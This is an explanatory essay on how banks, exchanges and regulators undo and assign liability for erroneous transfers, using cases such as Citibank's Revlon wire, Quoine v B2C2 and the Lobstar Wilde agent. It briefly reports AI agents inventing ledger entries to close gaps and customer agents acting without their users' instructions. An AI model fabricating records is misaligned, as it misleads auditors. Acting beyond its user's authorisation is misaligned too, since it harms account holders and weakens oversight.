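The exchange rule covers only trades made far from the market price. For a share that trades at $50.10, the price normally has to be off by at least 3%, or about $1.50. If a post-trade agent detects on Monday night that the broker sold 1,000 shares at $49, the exchange will not help, because the error is too small and the half-hour limit has passed. The broker can either ask the buyer to cancel the trade or accept a loss of $1,100.

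### Citibank's $894 million, August 2020

Citibank mistakenly sent about $900 million to lenders and needed more than two years to win the right to get all of it back. People made the mistake using ordinary loan software, with no AI agent involved. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, set out these facts in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022).

The cosmetics company Revlon had a $1.8 billion loan due in 2023, and Citibank collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020, five of the lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for a newer one. Revlon decided to pay all the lenders the $7.8 million in interest they had earned so far, and sent Citibank the money.

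The easiest way to do this in Flexcube, Citibank's loan program, was to enter the whole loan as repaid and send the principal to a "wash account", an internal account from which no money leaves the bank. Flexcube sent every payment out as a wire by default. To override this, according to the manual, the user had to tick three boxes, FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, and enter the wash account number for each. The employee who entered the payment filled in only PRINCIPAL.

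Citibank required three people to approve such a payment. A second employee checked the entry and a senior manager gave the final approval, but both believed, like the first employee, that one box was enough. Flexcube then showed a warning that funds would leave the bank, without giving the amount, which was about 115 times what the second employee expected. He clicked "YES" because the interest was supposed to leave.

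All three approvers missed the error because they misunderstood how Flexcube worked in the same way. An ordinary program could have caught it by comparing the $902 million about to leave with the $7.8 million Revlon had sent, without knowing anything about the form's boxes. An agent that fills in such a form needs the same outside check, since it may also misunderstand a default setting.

The second employee noticed the difference during reconciliation at about 9 a.m. the next day and reported it at 9:37. His manager at first blamed the software and warned colleagues that the wash account did not work. Citibank began asking for the money at about 2:25 p.m., nearly five hours after the report, and sent its requests in three batches over two days. By then, four of the investment managers who later refused to pay already knew about the money. One of them, Symphony, had told a custodian to record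 it as a repayment of the loan.

Managers for about 200 lenders returned around $385 million. Ten managers, acting for 126 other lenders, kept about $500 million.

### Why the lenders had to give it back

New York law usually requires people to return money they receive by mistake. But under an exception called discharge for value, a creditor who mistakenly receives money it is owed can keep it if the creditor did not lie to get it and had no notice of the mistake. New York's highest court adopted this exception in 1991 in Banque Worms, where a bank had mistakenly sent nearly $2 million to repay a client's loan that was already due. The court wanted recipients of wire transfers to be able to treat them as final.

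Jesse Furman, the trial judge in the Citibank case, found that the lenders met these conditions and let them keep the $500 million. Revlon owed them the money, the amounts matched the debt to the penny, and in his view nothing had put them on notice of the mistake.

The appeal court disagreed. It held that the exception covers only a creditor who is entitled to the money at the time, and this loan was not due for another three years. It also held that the lenders had notice of the mistake, because they knew enough that a prudent person would have asked about the payment and discovered it.

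The loan agreement required advance notice of any early repayment, and no one had received such notice. The statements Citibank sent with the payment mentioned only interest. Revlon was short of cash, and Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) notes that Revlon's debt was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. At 2:06 p.m. on 12 August, about 20 minutes before the first requests to return the money, a bank acting for most of the managers' clients filed a lawsuit alleging that Revlon was insolvent by as much as $1.71 billion. Someone at Allstate, one of the managers, had asked that morning whether there could be a mistake, though she later testified that she meant a mistake in the report of the payment. None of the ten managers called Citibank or Revlon.

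The lenders had no practical reason to call, since learning the truth could only have cost them the money. The Second Circuit therefore considered what a recipient would have done if a mistaken payment would cause them a loss they could avoid by finding out. It decided that such a person would have called. Judge Park agreed with the result in a separate opinion in *In re: Citibank August 11, 2020* (2022), describing discharge for value as a narrow defence.

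Under the judgment, a firm whose post-trade agent books an unexpected $10 million as an early repayment also probably can't keep the money by arguing that the agent detected nothing odd. The agent should pass such a payment to staff, who should call the sender.

Citibank sued the first manager on 17 August, six days after the payment, and the others within three days. The trial court promptly ordered all of them not to move the money, and they agreed to extend the orders until the end of the trial. Otherwise they could have passed it on to investors. Revlon went bankrupt in June 2022, before the appeal judgment, so Citibank had little prospect of recovering the whole sum from Revlon instead. According to Equipment Finance Advisor's *Inquiry Notice Resolves the Billion Dollar Blunder* (2022), the appeal court refused a rehearing on 12 October 2022, 26 months after it had last been possible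 to cancel the payment for nothing. (That was the moment before the second employee clicked "YES".)

Judge Furman called the mistaken wire one of the biggest blunders in banking history. Dickinson Law reports that five such wires, each for hundreds of millions of dollars, had become public since 2014.

### Quoine v B2C2: a reversal that broke the contract

Citibank had a right to its money but could not take it back by itself. Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, could reverse some absurd trades in minutes because it controlled the accounts on both sides, but its contract did not allow it to. The trades were made by conventional deterministic programs, not AI agents.

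According to the Singapore Court of Appeal in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the trades happened after Quoine's program stopped making new offers on its exchange. The program copied prices from elsewhere and had placed most of the exchange's standing offers to buy and sell. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, which then could not read outside prices. The existing offers ran out over the next six days.

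Two customers had borrowed the cryptocurrency ether from Quoine, an exchange. With few offers left on the exchange, its software calculated that they might be unable to repay, and automatically bought ether for them with bitcoin, another cryptocurrency, at the best price available. That price soon came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program normally calculated prices from other people's offers. When there were too few offers, the program used a figure its programmer had set in advance, 10 bitcoin per ether, while the market rate was about 0.04.

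B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades. At the market rate, the ether would have sold for about 12 bitcoin. When Quoine found out the next day, it cancelled the trades and reversed the entries in the accounts, and B2C2 sued.

Under Quoine's terms of use, a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine relied on a risk statement on its website that allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the trial judge held that the statement had never become part of the contract. He also refused to read in an unwritten right to cancel, which would have contradicted the terms. The appeal court agreed that Quoine had no contractual right to reverse the trades.

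Quoine also argued that the trades were void because the borrowers had bought by mistake. A mistake by one side cancels a contract only if the other side knew of it or, under a more flexible rule, should have known. Two programs had made these contracts, and a program has no knowledge in this sense, so the trial judge asked what B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had known and intended when he wrote the software. Boonen had first tried a much higher fallback price. He chose the final one to keep the program running and did not think anyone was likely to pay it. The judge called this opportunistic but not sinister.

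WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* explains that the appeal court still examined the programmer's knowledge, but over a longer period, from programming until the contract forms. A court would ask whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the program's offer, and whether he acted to take advantage of that mistake. If Boonen had learned on 18 April that the exchange was running out of offers and left his program on to profit from the shortage, B2C2 might have lost.

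B2C2 won its contract claim by a majority of four judges, as Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports. It did not get the bitcoin, because the trial judge had refused to order Quoine to hand it over. The price had risen so much since 2017 that such an order would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. The judge left the damages for a later hearing.

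This test is hard to apply to an AI agent. Boonen typed the figure 10 himself, so a court could ask him why. If an agent built on a language model offers ether at 10 bitcoin, perhaps nobody chose that price or could have predicted it. A court might look instead at the people who wrote the prompt, set the limits or watched the agent trade, but the Singapore judgment's reasoning depends on the software doing only what its programmer told it to do.

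An exchange or post-trade firm should put its power to reverse trades into the contract before anything goes wrong. The contract should say how far a price has to be from the market, who decides, and how long they have. A rule that let Quoine cancel, within 24 hours, any trade priced more than 20% away from the outside market price would have covered all 13 trades.

### Lobstar Wilde, February 2026

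The clearest reported case of an irreversible transfer by an AI agent involved a joke account with a cryptocurrency wallet. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, used OpenClaw, a framework for building agents, to create an agent called Lobstar Wilde. He gave it an X account and $50,000 in the cryptocurrency solana. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and put 5% of the supply in its wallet. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the tokens and sending them to people who begged for money.

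On 22 February 2026, someone asked an AI agent for four solana, about $320, for an uncle with tetanus. The agent sent 52,439,283 tokens, worth about $440,000 at the market price, according to Chloe (2026) in *“Uncle was pinched by a lobster” tricked out of 440,000 dollars*.

Pash, writing as pashpashpash, explained the cause in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent's session had crashed hours earlier because a tool name exceeded a 200-character limit. OpenClaw normally saves important facts to disk before it shortens a long conversation, but a crash skips this step. Pash started a new session and had the agent read its old messages. These restored its practice of giving tokens away, but not its record that its wallet already held about 52 million of them. It bought roughly $300 worth, checked the balance only afterwards, and treated the whole balance as the new purchase.

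Chloe also reports an X user's theory that the agent misplaced the decimal point and meant to send about 52,439 tokens. Pash's explanation seems more likely because it accounts for the agent sending its full balance, which a thousandfold error would have matched only by coincidence. Still, nobody independent appears to have examined the logs, and the publicity helped the agent's wallet grow to more than $300,000 within days.

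The agent could not recover the tokens because no bank or network operator can reverse a transfer on the Solana blockchain. Only the holder of the receiving wallet's key could return them. He sold them within about 15 minutes for around $40,000, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, and the buyers then owned them. Some issuers of dollar-backed tokens can freeze them, but they have to act before the holder sells. Anyone suing the recipient would first have had to identify him, and he could have argued that the tokens were a gift.

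The loss was also smaller than the headlines suggested. Selling that many tokens at once would have driven down the price, so the agent probably couldn't have gotten $440,000 for them either.

Either of two simple controls outside the model would probably have prevented the transfer. A program could have read the wallet's balance before and after the purchase and let the agent give away only the difference. Alternatively, the wallet could have refused any gift above $500 or delayed it for a day so that Pash had time to cancel it. On a blockchain, the owner can reverse a payment without anyone else's help only during a delay like this.

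### Giving a frozen customer her money back

A bank can easily lift a wrong account freeze, but only if it learns of the mistake. Suppose a fraud-detection agent freezes an account holding a customer's £2,400 wages three days before her rent is due.

A customer whose bank has frozen her account first needs to know about the freeze, what she can send to prove her case, and when someone will decide. Many customers find out only when a shop declines their card. If the bank suspects money laundering, the law may forbid it to explain the freeze, but it can usually still tell her how to complain.

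Her appeal should go to a person who had no part in the freeze and has the power to end it. If the agent also handles appeals, it may make the same mistake from the same evidence. The bank should set a deadline for deciding the appeal and specify what happens if nobody meets it, as with the one-hour limit on unapproved freezes.

While she waits, the bank can release part of the money. If q is the probability that she is honest, H the harm that the early release would prevent and A the amount released, early release makes sense when

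qH > (1 − q)A

This assumes the bank loses the whole amount if she is a fraudster. With q at 30% and A at £300, the harm has to exceed £700. Once she has shown her passport and a payslip, q might rise to 80%, and the harm has to exceed only £75. A missed rent payment easily does that. The bank can lower the risk further by paying her landlord directly.

Unfreezing the account doesn't undo all the harm to the customer. Her rent payment may have failed, her employer's next transfer may have bounced, and the bank may have reported her to a fraud database that other banks check. The bank should fix each of these problems and reimburse the costs she can show, as US regulators required Bank of America to do for its frozen benefit cards.

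If a faulty update makes the agent freeze 900 accounts, the bank should not wait for every customer to appeal. Reviewing the accounts individually, at 12 minutes each, would take 180 hours. The bank can instead find every freeze that the faulty version made for the same reason and release those accounts together, except any with separate evidence of fraud. This also helps customers who never complained.

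In the European Union, a customer may have a legal right to a human review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Freezing somebody's wages probably has such an effect. A firm may still make these decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the customer explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them. In the first two cases, the customer can give her side, contest the decision and demand that a person review it. In the third, the law that authorises the decision must provide suitable safeguards.

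In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculated credit scores and left lending decisions to banks. The court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it in deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, a fraud agent's recommendation to freeze an account could count as an automated decision if clerks nearly always follow it, even if the bank argues that the clerks decide. The judgment concerned credit scores, though, and does not settle how much a clerk has to do before a freeze stops being automated. Records of how often clerks disagree with the agent, and how well they catch planted errors, would be useful evidence for the bank.

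Britain changed its version of these rules in 2025 to allow more automated decisions, but kept a right to human intervention. The United States has no general equivalent, although federal law gives consumers a procedure for disputing errors in electronic transfers.

### Correcting the books without deleting anything

After reversing an error, the firm has to correct its records. Suppose an agent posts a £500 fee to Mrs Ahmed's account instead of Mr Ahmed's. Leaving the wrong entry in place and adding a compensating entry is safer than deleting the wrong entry and writing a new one. A compensating entry is equal and opposite to the original and refers to it.

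| Entry | Account | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs Ahmed | −£500 | Fee |
| 2 | Mrs Ahmed | +£500 | Reverses entry 1, wrong customer |
| 3 | Mr Ahmed | −£500 | Fee, corrects entry 1 |

The balances are the same either way. But by the time anyone notices the error, entry 1 may already have reached Mrs Ahmed's statement, the interest calculation and the firm's tax records. If someone deletes it from the ledger, those records no longer match the ledger, and the next reconciliation produces an exception that nobody can explain. Suppose the fee also pushed her account below zero and the bank refused her next payment. An investigator can see why if all three entries are on file, but if entry 1 has been deleted, the refusal looks like a second error.

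Compensating entries can also be reversed if the correction was a mistake. If the fee was Mrs Ahmed's after all, the firm can reverse entries 2 and 3 in the same way. Interest needs a separate calculation, because the new entry doesn't change earlier balances. If a wrong debit of £10,000 stands for nine days at an annual interest rate of 4%, the bank owes the customer £9.86 in interest as well as the £10,000.

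A compensating entry corrects the books but doesn't bring back money that has left the firm. If an agent pays a £500 refund twice, adding £500 back to cash in the ledger would make the ledger disagree with the firm's bank account. The firm should instead record that the customer owes it £500, and clear that amount when the customer repays it or the firm stops trying to recover it.

An agent can prepare these entries, but software should control how they reach the ledger. The agent should have no permission to delete or edit entries. The software should accept a reversal only if it names an existing entry, has the opposite amount, and is the first reversal of that entry. An idempotency key built from the original entry, such as "entry-1-reversal", stops a retry after a timeout from crediting Mrs Ahmed twice. These conditions also make it much harder for an agent to invent an entry to close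 a gap, as the models did in AccountingBench, because every reversal must refer to an entry already in the ledger.

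## Which firm and which manager answers for an error

When a bank can't fully undo an agent's error, someone has to bear the remaining loss. Regulators in several countries start from the rule that a financial firm is responsible for what its software does, whoever built it. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that hold firms accountable for AI in their services even if a third party developed or runs it, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, took the same position on agents in November. In the United States, FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, said in October that firms' obligations "don't change because of AI", as IT Brew's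 *How FINRA is using AI* reports.

This rule determines which firm answers for an error, but not how much the firm owes the customer or whether any of its managers should have prevented the error.

### One wrong block and one missed scam

Suppose a British bank buys its fraud agent from a software company, which runs it on a language model from a third firm. On Thursday night the software company switches to a newer version of the model. On Friday the agent gets two £900 transfers wrong. It blocks one customer's deposit to a real builder, who charges her £60 for the cancelled day, and releases another customer's deposit to a fraudster posing as a builder.

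The first customer still has her £900. British banks may delay a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, but they must tell the customer and cover any interest or charges the delay causes her. The bank therefore owes her £60. If it refuses, she can complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can also award money for distress. No court appears to have decided whether an AI agent's fraud alert alone counts as reasonable grounds.

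The second customer can use Britain's mandatory reimbursement rules for transfer scams. Her bank must normally refund her within five business days. It may deduct up to £100, and it collects half of the refund from the payee's bank. With the full deduction, she gets £800 and each bank pays £400. The banks owe the money even if releasing the payment was a sensible decision, so she doesn't have to show that the agent made a mistake. They can refuse if she was grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring a specific warning, unless she was vulnerable to the scam.

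Splitting the refund changes the bank's incentives. If a wrong block costs £10 and the bank counts only its own £400 loss from a fraud, it will block a transfer when the chance of fraud is above 10/410, or 2.4%. If it counts everybody's loss of £900, the threshold is 10/910, or 1.1%. A bank that considers only its own costs will therefore release a transfer with a 2% chance of fraud, although blocking it would be better for the two banks and the customer combined.

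Neither customer has a contract with the software company, so both claim against the bank. The duties within the bank and among its suppliers are roughly as follows.

| Who | Before the errors | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Business owner (the manager who runs fraud operations) | Sets the agent's permissions and thresholds, and decides whether to accept a new model | Pays the customers and looks for other payments with the same fault |
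| Risk function (staff who check the business independently) | Insists on tests before the new model goes live | Tells the board how the change got through |
| Software company | Gives whatever notice and service the contract promises | Pays the bank damages, up to the cap in the contract |
| Board | Sets the losses and error rates the bank will accept, and asks for the results | Answers to regulators and shareholders |

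The business owner doesn't personally owe either customer anything, but she may have to answer to the regulator, and Britain has a law that provides for this.

### What a senior manager has to show

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied since 2016. It responds to problems that emerged in the financial crisis and makes senior decision-makers accountable, according to the Bank of England's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026). Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. To penalise a manager for a failure in one of those areas, the regulator must prove that the firm broke a requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity at the time, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

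Two wrong decisions on a Friday don't meet this test. The missed scam may not involve a breach, since the rules allow for banks missing some scams and require them to pay when they do. The regulator would have a much stronger case if the bank had put a new model into use without testing it.

Under the regime, a manager can be fined for failing to supervise a supplier properly, as happened in a case that involved no AI agent. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them had trouble using their accounts afterwards. SABIS, a company in the same Spanish banking group, ran the platform. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. The next year they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not obtained enough assurance that SABIS was ready. A manager who buys a fraud agent therefore can't expect to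 avoid a penalty just because another company built it.

The FCA's November statement applies the same idea to agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks and ensure that controls and escalation arrangements suit those risks. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* adds that a firm should be able to show how much autonomy its systems have and how it would control them under stress. Greenberg Traurig's *AI In UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA's examples of good practice, which it had published in October, include keeping human oversight meaningful and not treating it as a box-ticking exercise. Neither document creates new rules.

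The business owner would be in a good position on Friday's errors if she could produce a contract that requires notice of model changes, a rule that suspends the agent's permission to release payments until the new model passes its tests, and the daily error figures she received. *Does Your AI Need a Boss?*, by lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, similarly argues that well-designed controls help a firm demonstrate responsible governance even when an agent misbehaves. It advises firms to distinguish what an agent can access from what it has authority to do.

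### The same scam in Europe and America

A customer in Paris or Chicago who sent €900 or $900 to the fake builder would probably have to bear the loss herself.

Under the EU's current payment rules, customers generally bear the loss on a transfer they authorised. A new Payment Services Regulation keeps this rule but adds exceptions. Binar, a website that summarises the regulation, describes two. The bank must refund a customer if the fraudster posed as the bank and the customer promptly reports the fraud to the bank and the police. It must also refund a customer if the fraud happened because the bank did not properly carry out required controls, such as checking the payee's name. The fake builder did not pose as the bank, so the customer in that case could rely only on the second exception. She would get no refund if the bank's controls met the legal standard, even if the agent judged the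 case badly.

Negotiators agreed on the regulation in November 2025. Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) reports that the final texts came out on 23 April 2026 but still had to be formally adopted. Finologee, a payment software vendor, expected official publication in the second half of 2026 and says most of the rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force. On that timetable, they would apply from spring 2028 at the earliest.

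American federal law requires banks to refund unauthorised transfers, such as those a thief makes with a stolen phone. It generally doesn't cover a transfer that the customer was tricked into making. An American bank that counts only its own losses therefore has little financial reason, apart from keeping its customers, to stop a fraudster posing as a builder.

### Which rules about AI cover a fraud agent

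The payment rules assign losses but don't specify how a bank should build or test an agent. Laws and guidance on AI might, but several don't cover fraud-detection agents.

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties, including record-keeping and human oversight, on uses it classifies as high-risk. One such use is judging whether a person is creditworthy, with an exception for AI that detects financial fraud. An agent that only screens payments does not judge creditworthiness, so it normally falls outside that category even without the exception. The exception matters more to a bank that uses one system both to detect fraudulent loan applications and to decide who gets a loan.

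The law firm William Fry reads the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) as making the scope of the exception depend largely on the system's intended purpose. The exception does not cover life and health insurers, so if their pricing system also detects fraud, it stays high-risk unless the fraud part is really a separate system. If a bank started using its fraud agent's scores to refuse overdrafts, it would change the agent's purpose. The bank could then count as the agent's provider under the Act and take on the duties that otherwise fall on the supplier.

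Suppliers can't easily avoid those duties either. According to DLA Piper (2026), a company that markets a general-purpose model for many sensitive uses may not escape the high-risk category just by excluding those uses in its terms of service. The guidelines are not binding, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The EU has postponed the duties for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

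American regulators set a different boundary in April 2026, when the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from wrong or misused models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving" (quoted in American Banker). At a bank with a system like SR-Fraud, it would therefore cover the classifier that screens every payment but not the language model that judges the risky ones.

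The agent is still subject to supervision. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that general risk management expectations continue to apply and that the agencies plan to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI.) The framework ties the strength of a bank's controls to the harm an agent could do, however simple or advanced the agent is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. In *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), Greenberg Traurig expects examiners to look more closely at payment agents and at systems that release fraud holds. Examiners may also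 ask whether the bank can reverse an agent's action. An agent that can only hold payments for an hour should therefore attract less attention than one that can also release them.

The OCC's framework creates no new requirements, and the agency doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) points out that the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do.

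The states supervise many smaller banks and non-bank payment firms. Their joint body, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, released its own AI framework for examiners in September. It includes questions to ask, documents to request and a worksheet for ranking uses of AI by risk. National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners* describes it as discretionary, and each state decides how much of it to use. Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026) reports that the framework subjects agents and third-party AI to closer scrutiny.

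Singapore's guidelines cover all AI and require firms to keep an inventory of their AI, listing the approved uses and the people accountable for each system. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, firms must meet some of the expectations from October 2027 and the rest a year later, and MAS will consult in 2027 on whether AI agents need more guidance.

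### Are the existing rules enough?

The FCA thinks its existing powers are largely sufficient. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told Parliament's Treasury Committee on 13 October 2026 that the priority was to make full use of them. Some firms object that holding managers accountable for AI they don't fully understand is too burdensome. HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that the FCA considers it reasonable to expect managers to understand the AI.

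The committee had concluded that regulators were not doing enough about AI. According to Addleshaw Goddard, it wanted the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how much assurance managers need before they can rely on these systems. In a speech quoted by the software vendor Aveni, Sheldon Mills, who leads an FCA review of AI in retail finance, asked what reasonable steps look like when the model a firm relies on "updates weekly". US state attorneys general have asked Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies that left agents out of their guidance. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported this in September, before the OCC issued its framework.

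Friday's two errors help separate the good objections from the weak ones. The customer whose builder was real gets her £60 whether or not anyone can explain why the agent blocked her payment. Anyone could have foreseen that a new model would make different mistakes from the old one, and that is reason enough to test it before using it, even though nobody could have foreseen that it would block a payment to this particular builder. Managers can't predict which invoice a clerk will mistype either, but they are still responsible for having someone check.

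Whether the scam victim gets her money back depends on the refund rules, regardless of whether anyone understands the agent. In Britain she gets most of it back. In America she would probably get nothing, because making someone accountable for the agent doesn't create a right to a refund.

Mills's question is harder to answer. If the supplier changes the model every week, the bank cannot finish a 15-day shadow run of 30,000 cases. After seven days it has 14,000, and even if all of them are correct, the bank can only conclude from the rule of three that the error rate is below about one in 4,700. A bank that needs better evidence has to either insist that the supplier keep each version available for several weeks or give the agent less authority. A small bank may not have the bargaining power to insist. The regulator could say how much testing is enough for an agent with a given authority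 limit, but it has not yet done so.

For now, fewer agents may raise this problem than the debate suggests. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed financial firms in 2026, and 80% of the 105 that answered in full had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. In those cases a person can still explain the decision, though someone who nearly always follows the agent may not be able to explain much. The respondents also don't represent the whole industry.

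### What the bank can get back from its supplier and insurer

A bank that has compensated its customers for an error will want the software company to share the cost. But suppliers of business software commonly limit their liability to the fees paid over the past year and exclude indirect losses such as lost business.

Suppose the bank pays £600,000 a year for the agent, and the faulty update costs it £2.4 million in refunds, compensation and overtime. If the software company's liability is capped at one year's fees, the bank can recover at most a quarter of its loss. It also has to prove that the software company broke the contract. If the contract promises only 99.9% availability, the company has not broken it when the agent is available but makes errors. The company's own contract with the model's developer may have an even lower cap, so it has good reason to resist a higher cap in its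 contract with the bank.

The bank can pay more for a higher cap, but other terms may be worth more. If the supplier had been required to give notice of each change to the model or prompt, the bank could have tested Thursday's version. A right to return to the old version would have let it end the errors sooner. It also needs access to the supplier's logs. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires contracts with technology suppliers to provide for help during an incident, free or at a price agreed in advance. If a supplier's AI remains too risky, MAS suggests that the firm consider limiting, suspending or replacing it.

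Insurance cover for an agent's error is even less certain. A bank typically has separate policies for crime, cyber attacks and claims that it served customers negligently. A crime policy usually covers losses caused by a thief or a dishonest employee, and a cyber policy usually covers losses caused by an attack or a system failure. If an agent pays the wrong supplier by mistake, the loss may fall under neither policy. Insurers may also treat scam refunds as an ordinary cost of running a bank. A study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT found significant gaps in standard policies, according to American Banker. It also found that American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, probably from a very small number.

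Under most policies, the bank also bears the first part of each loss. With an excess of £250,000, insurance would not cover either £900 transfer and would pay only for a fault that affects hundreds of customers. No policy will pay a British manager's fine, because the FCA forbids firms from insuring against its penalties or paying them on behalf of employees.

### Records that let someone reconstruct the error

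To claim against the supplier, defend a manager or answer a customer, the bank has to show what happened on Friday. FINRA warned in its 2026 oversight report that an agent's many steps can make its results hard to trace or explain. The bank should therefore store at least the following for every decision.

| Record | For the blocked £900 transfer | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, and when it changed | Whether Thursday's update caused the error |
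| Instructions | The full prompt, the thresholds and the authority limits in force | Whether the bank's own wording caused it |
| Data seen | The payee's details, the customer's history and her reply, as they stood on Friday | Whether the agent had wrong or missing facts |
| Tools called | Each lookup and action, with the answer that came back | Whether a lookup failed or opened the wrong account |
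| Approvals | Who approved, what the screen showed and for how long | Whether a person could have caught it |
| Time | The time of every step, from a single clock | Whether anyone could still have stopped it |

Software outside the agent should write these records, and the agent should be unable to change them. The agent's explanation is also worth storing, but only as another of its outputs, because it may not describe what led to the decision.

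The bank can use the records to run the case again, but one repeat proves little. Suppose the bank runs Friday's case 100 times on each version of the model. If the old version blocks the payment 4 times and the new version blocks it 71 times, the update almost certainly made the error much more likely. The bank can run this test only if the supplier still has the old version, which is another reason for the contract to require the supplier to keep it.

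Records also have to be available when a customer complains. A British scam victim can claim up to 13 months after the last payment, and the Financial Ombudsman Service can generally consider events from the past six years. A supplier that deletes its logs after 30 days will usually have none left when the complaint arrives. Because the logs contain customers' financial histories, the bank should restrict who can read them.

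Singapore has the beginnings of a common standard in *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, a white paper that MAS and a group of firms published in July 2026. The paper proposes a framework for governing agents' actions, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). Fintech News Singapore reports that the paper covers how a firm authorises an action, when a person has to step in, and what the firm records about important decisions.

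### Reporting a serious failure

A bank does not have to report a single wrongly blocked transfer to a regulator, but a larger failure can start a short reporting deadline, so the bank needs its records quickly. Under DORA, which has applied to EU financial firms since January 2025, a firm has to report major technology incidents in three stages.

| Report | Deadline | If staff notice the fault at 10 a.m. on Monday and classify it as major at 3 p.m. |
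|---|---|---|
| Initial notification | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and normally no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it | 7 p.m. on Monday |
| Intermediate report | 72 hours after the initial notification | 7 p.m. on Thursday, if the first report went in at the deadline |
| Final report | One month after the latest intermediate report | About a month later |

An incident that affects a critical service usually counts as major if it meets two of the law's further criteria. These include affecting more than 10% of the service's customers, lasting more than 24 hours and costing more than €100,000. If an agent wrongly freezes the accounts of 900 of a bank's two million customers, the incident affects only 0.045% of them. But if the freezes last 30 hours and cost the bank €130,000, the incident meets the duration and cost criteria, and the bank has to report it.

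The law defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services. If a faulty update breaks an agent, that probably counts as an incident. It is less clear whether bad decisions by an agent that is running normally also count, although the effect on customers whose accounts are frozen would be almost the same.

According to Legal 500, Britain's FCA has said its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. If an agent proposed freezing 900 accounts and an approver refused, that could count as a near-miss, but a bank that logs only completed actions would have no record of it.

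## When a customer's own agent makes the mistake

A bank that buys a faulty fraud agent is responsible to its customers for the agent's errors. But several large American banks now tell customers that if they choose an agent themselves and give it their password, they are responsible for whatever it does. US law on electronic transfers partly supports the banks' position, but it also gives customers rights that a bank can't remove by changing its terms.

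### What banks found in customers' accounts

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an AI assistant that can carry out tasks for its user, including managing money. On 22 October Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that large American banks were finding outside agents operating in customers' accounts. Customers had usually given the agents their usernames and passwords, which most banks forbid. Unnamed sources also described agents that phoned call centres or seemed to act without their users' instructions. One bank executive said the bank struggled to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent or the agent had got in by itself.

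Banks struggle to handle an agent's mistakes because an agent that logs in with the customer's password looks exactly like the customer. It has all her permissions, and the bank keeps no separate record of what it did.

Mills later gave a calmer account in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. She said the agents weren't hacking or draining accounts and were largely following their users' instructions. As an example of an unapproved action, she described an agent that called a bank to complain without first asking the account holder. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* notes that there are no confirmed reports of customers losing money in these events.

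Only the broker Charles Schwab gives figures. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said it was blocking "tens and twenties" of attempts by major agents each week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. That is very few for a large broker, but Schwab can count only the agents it recognises.

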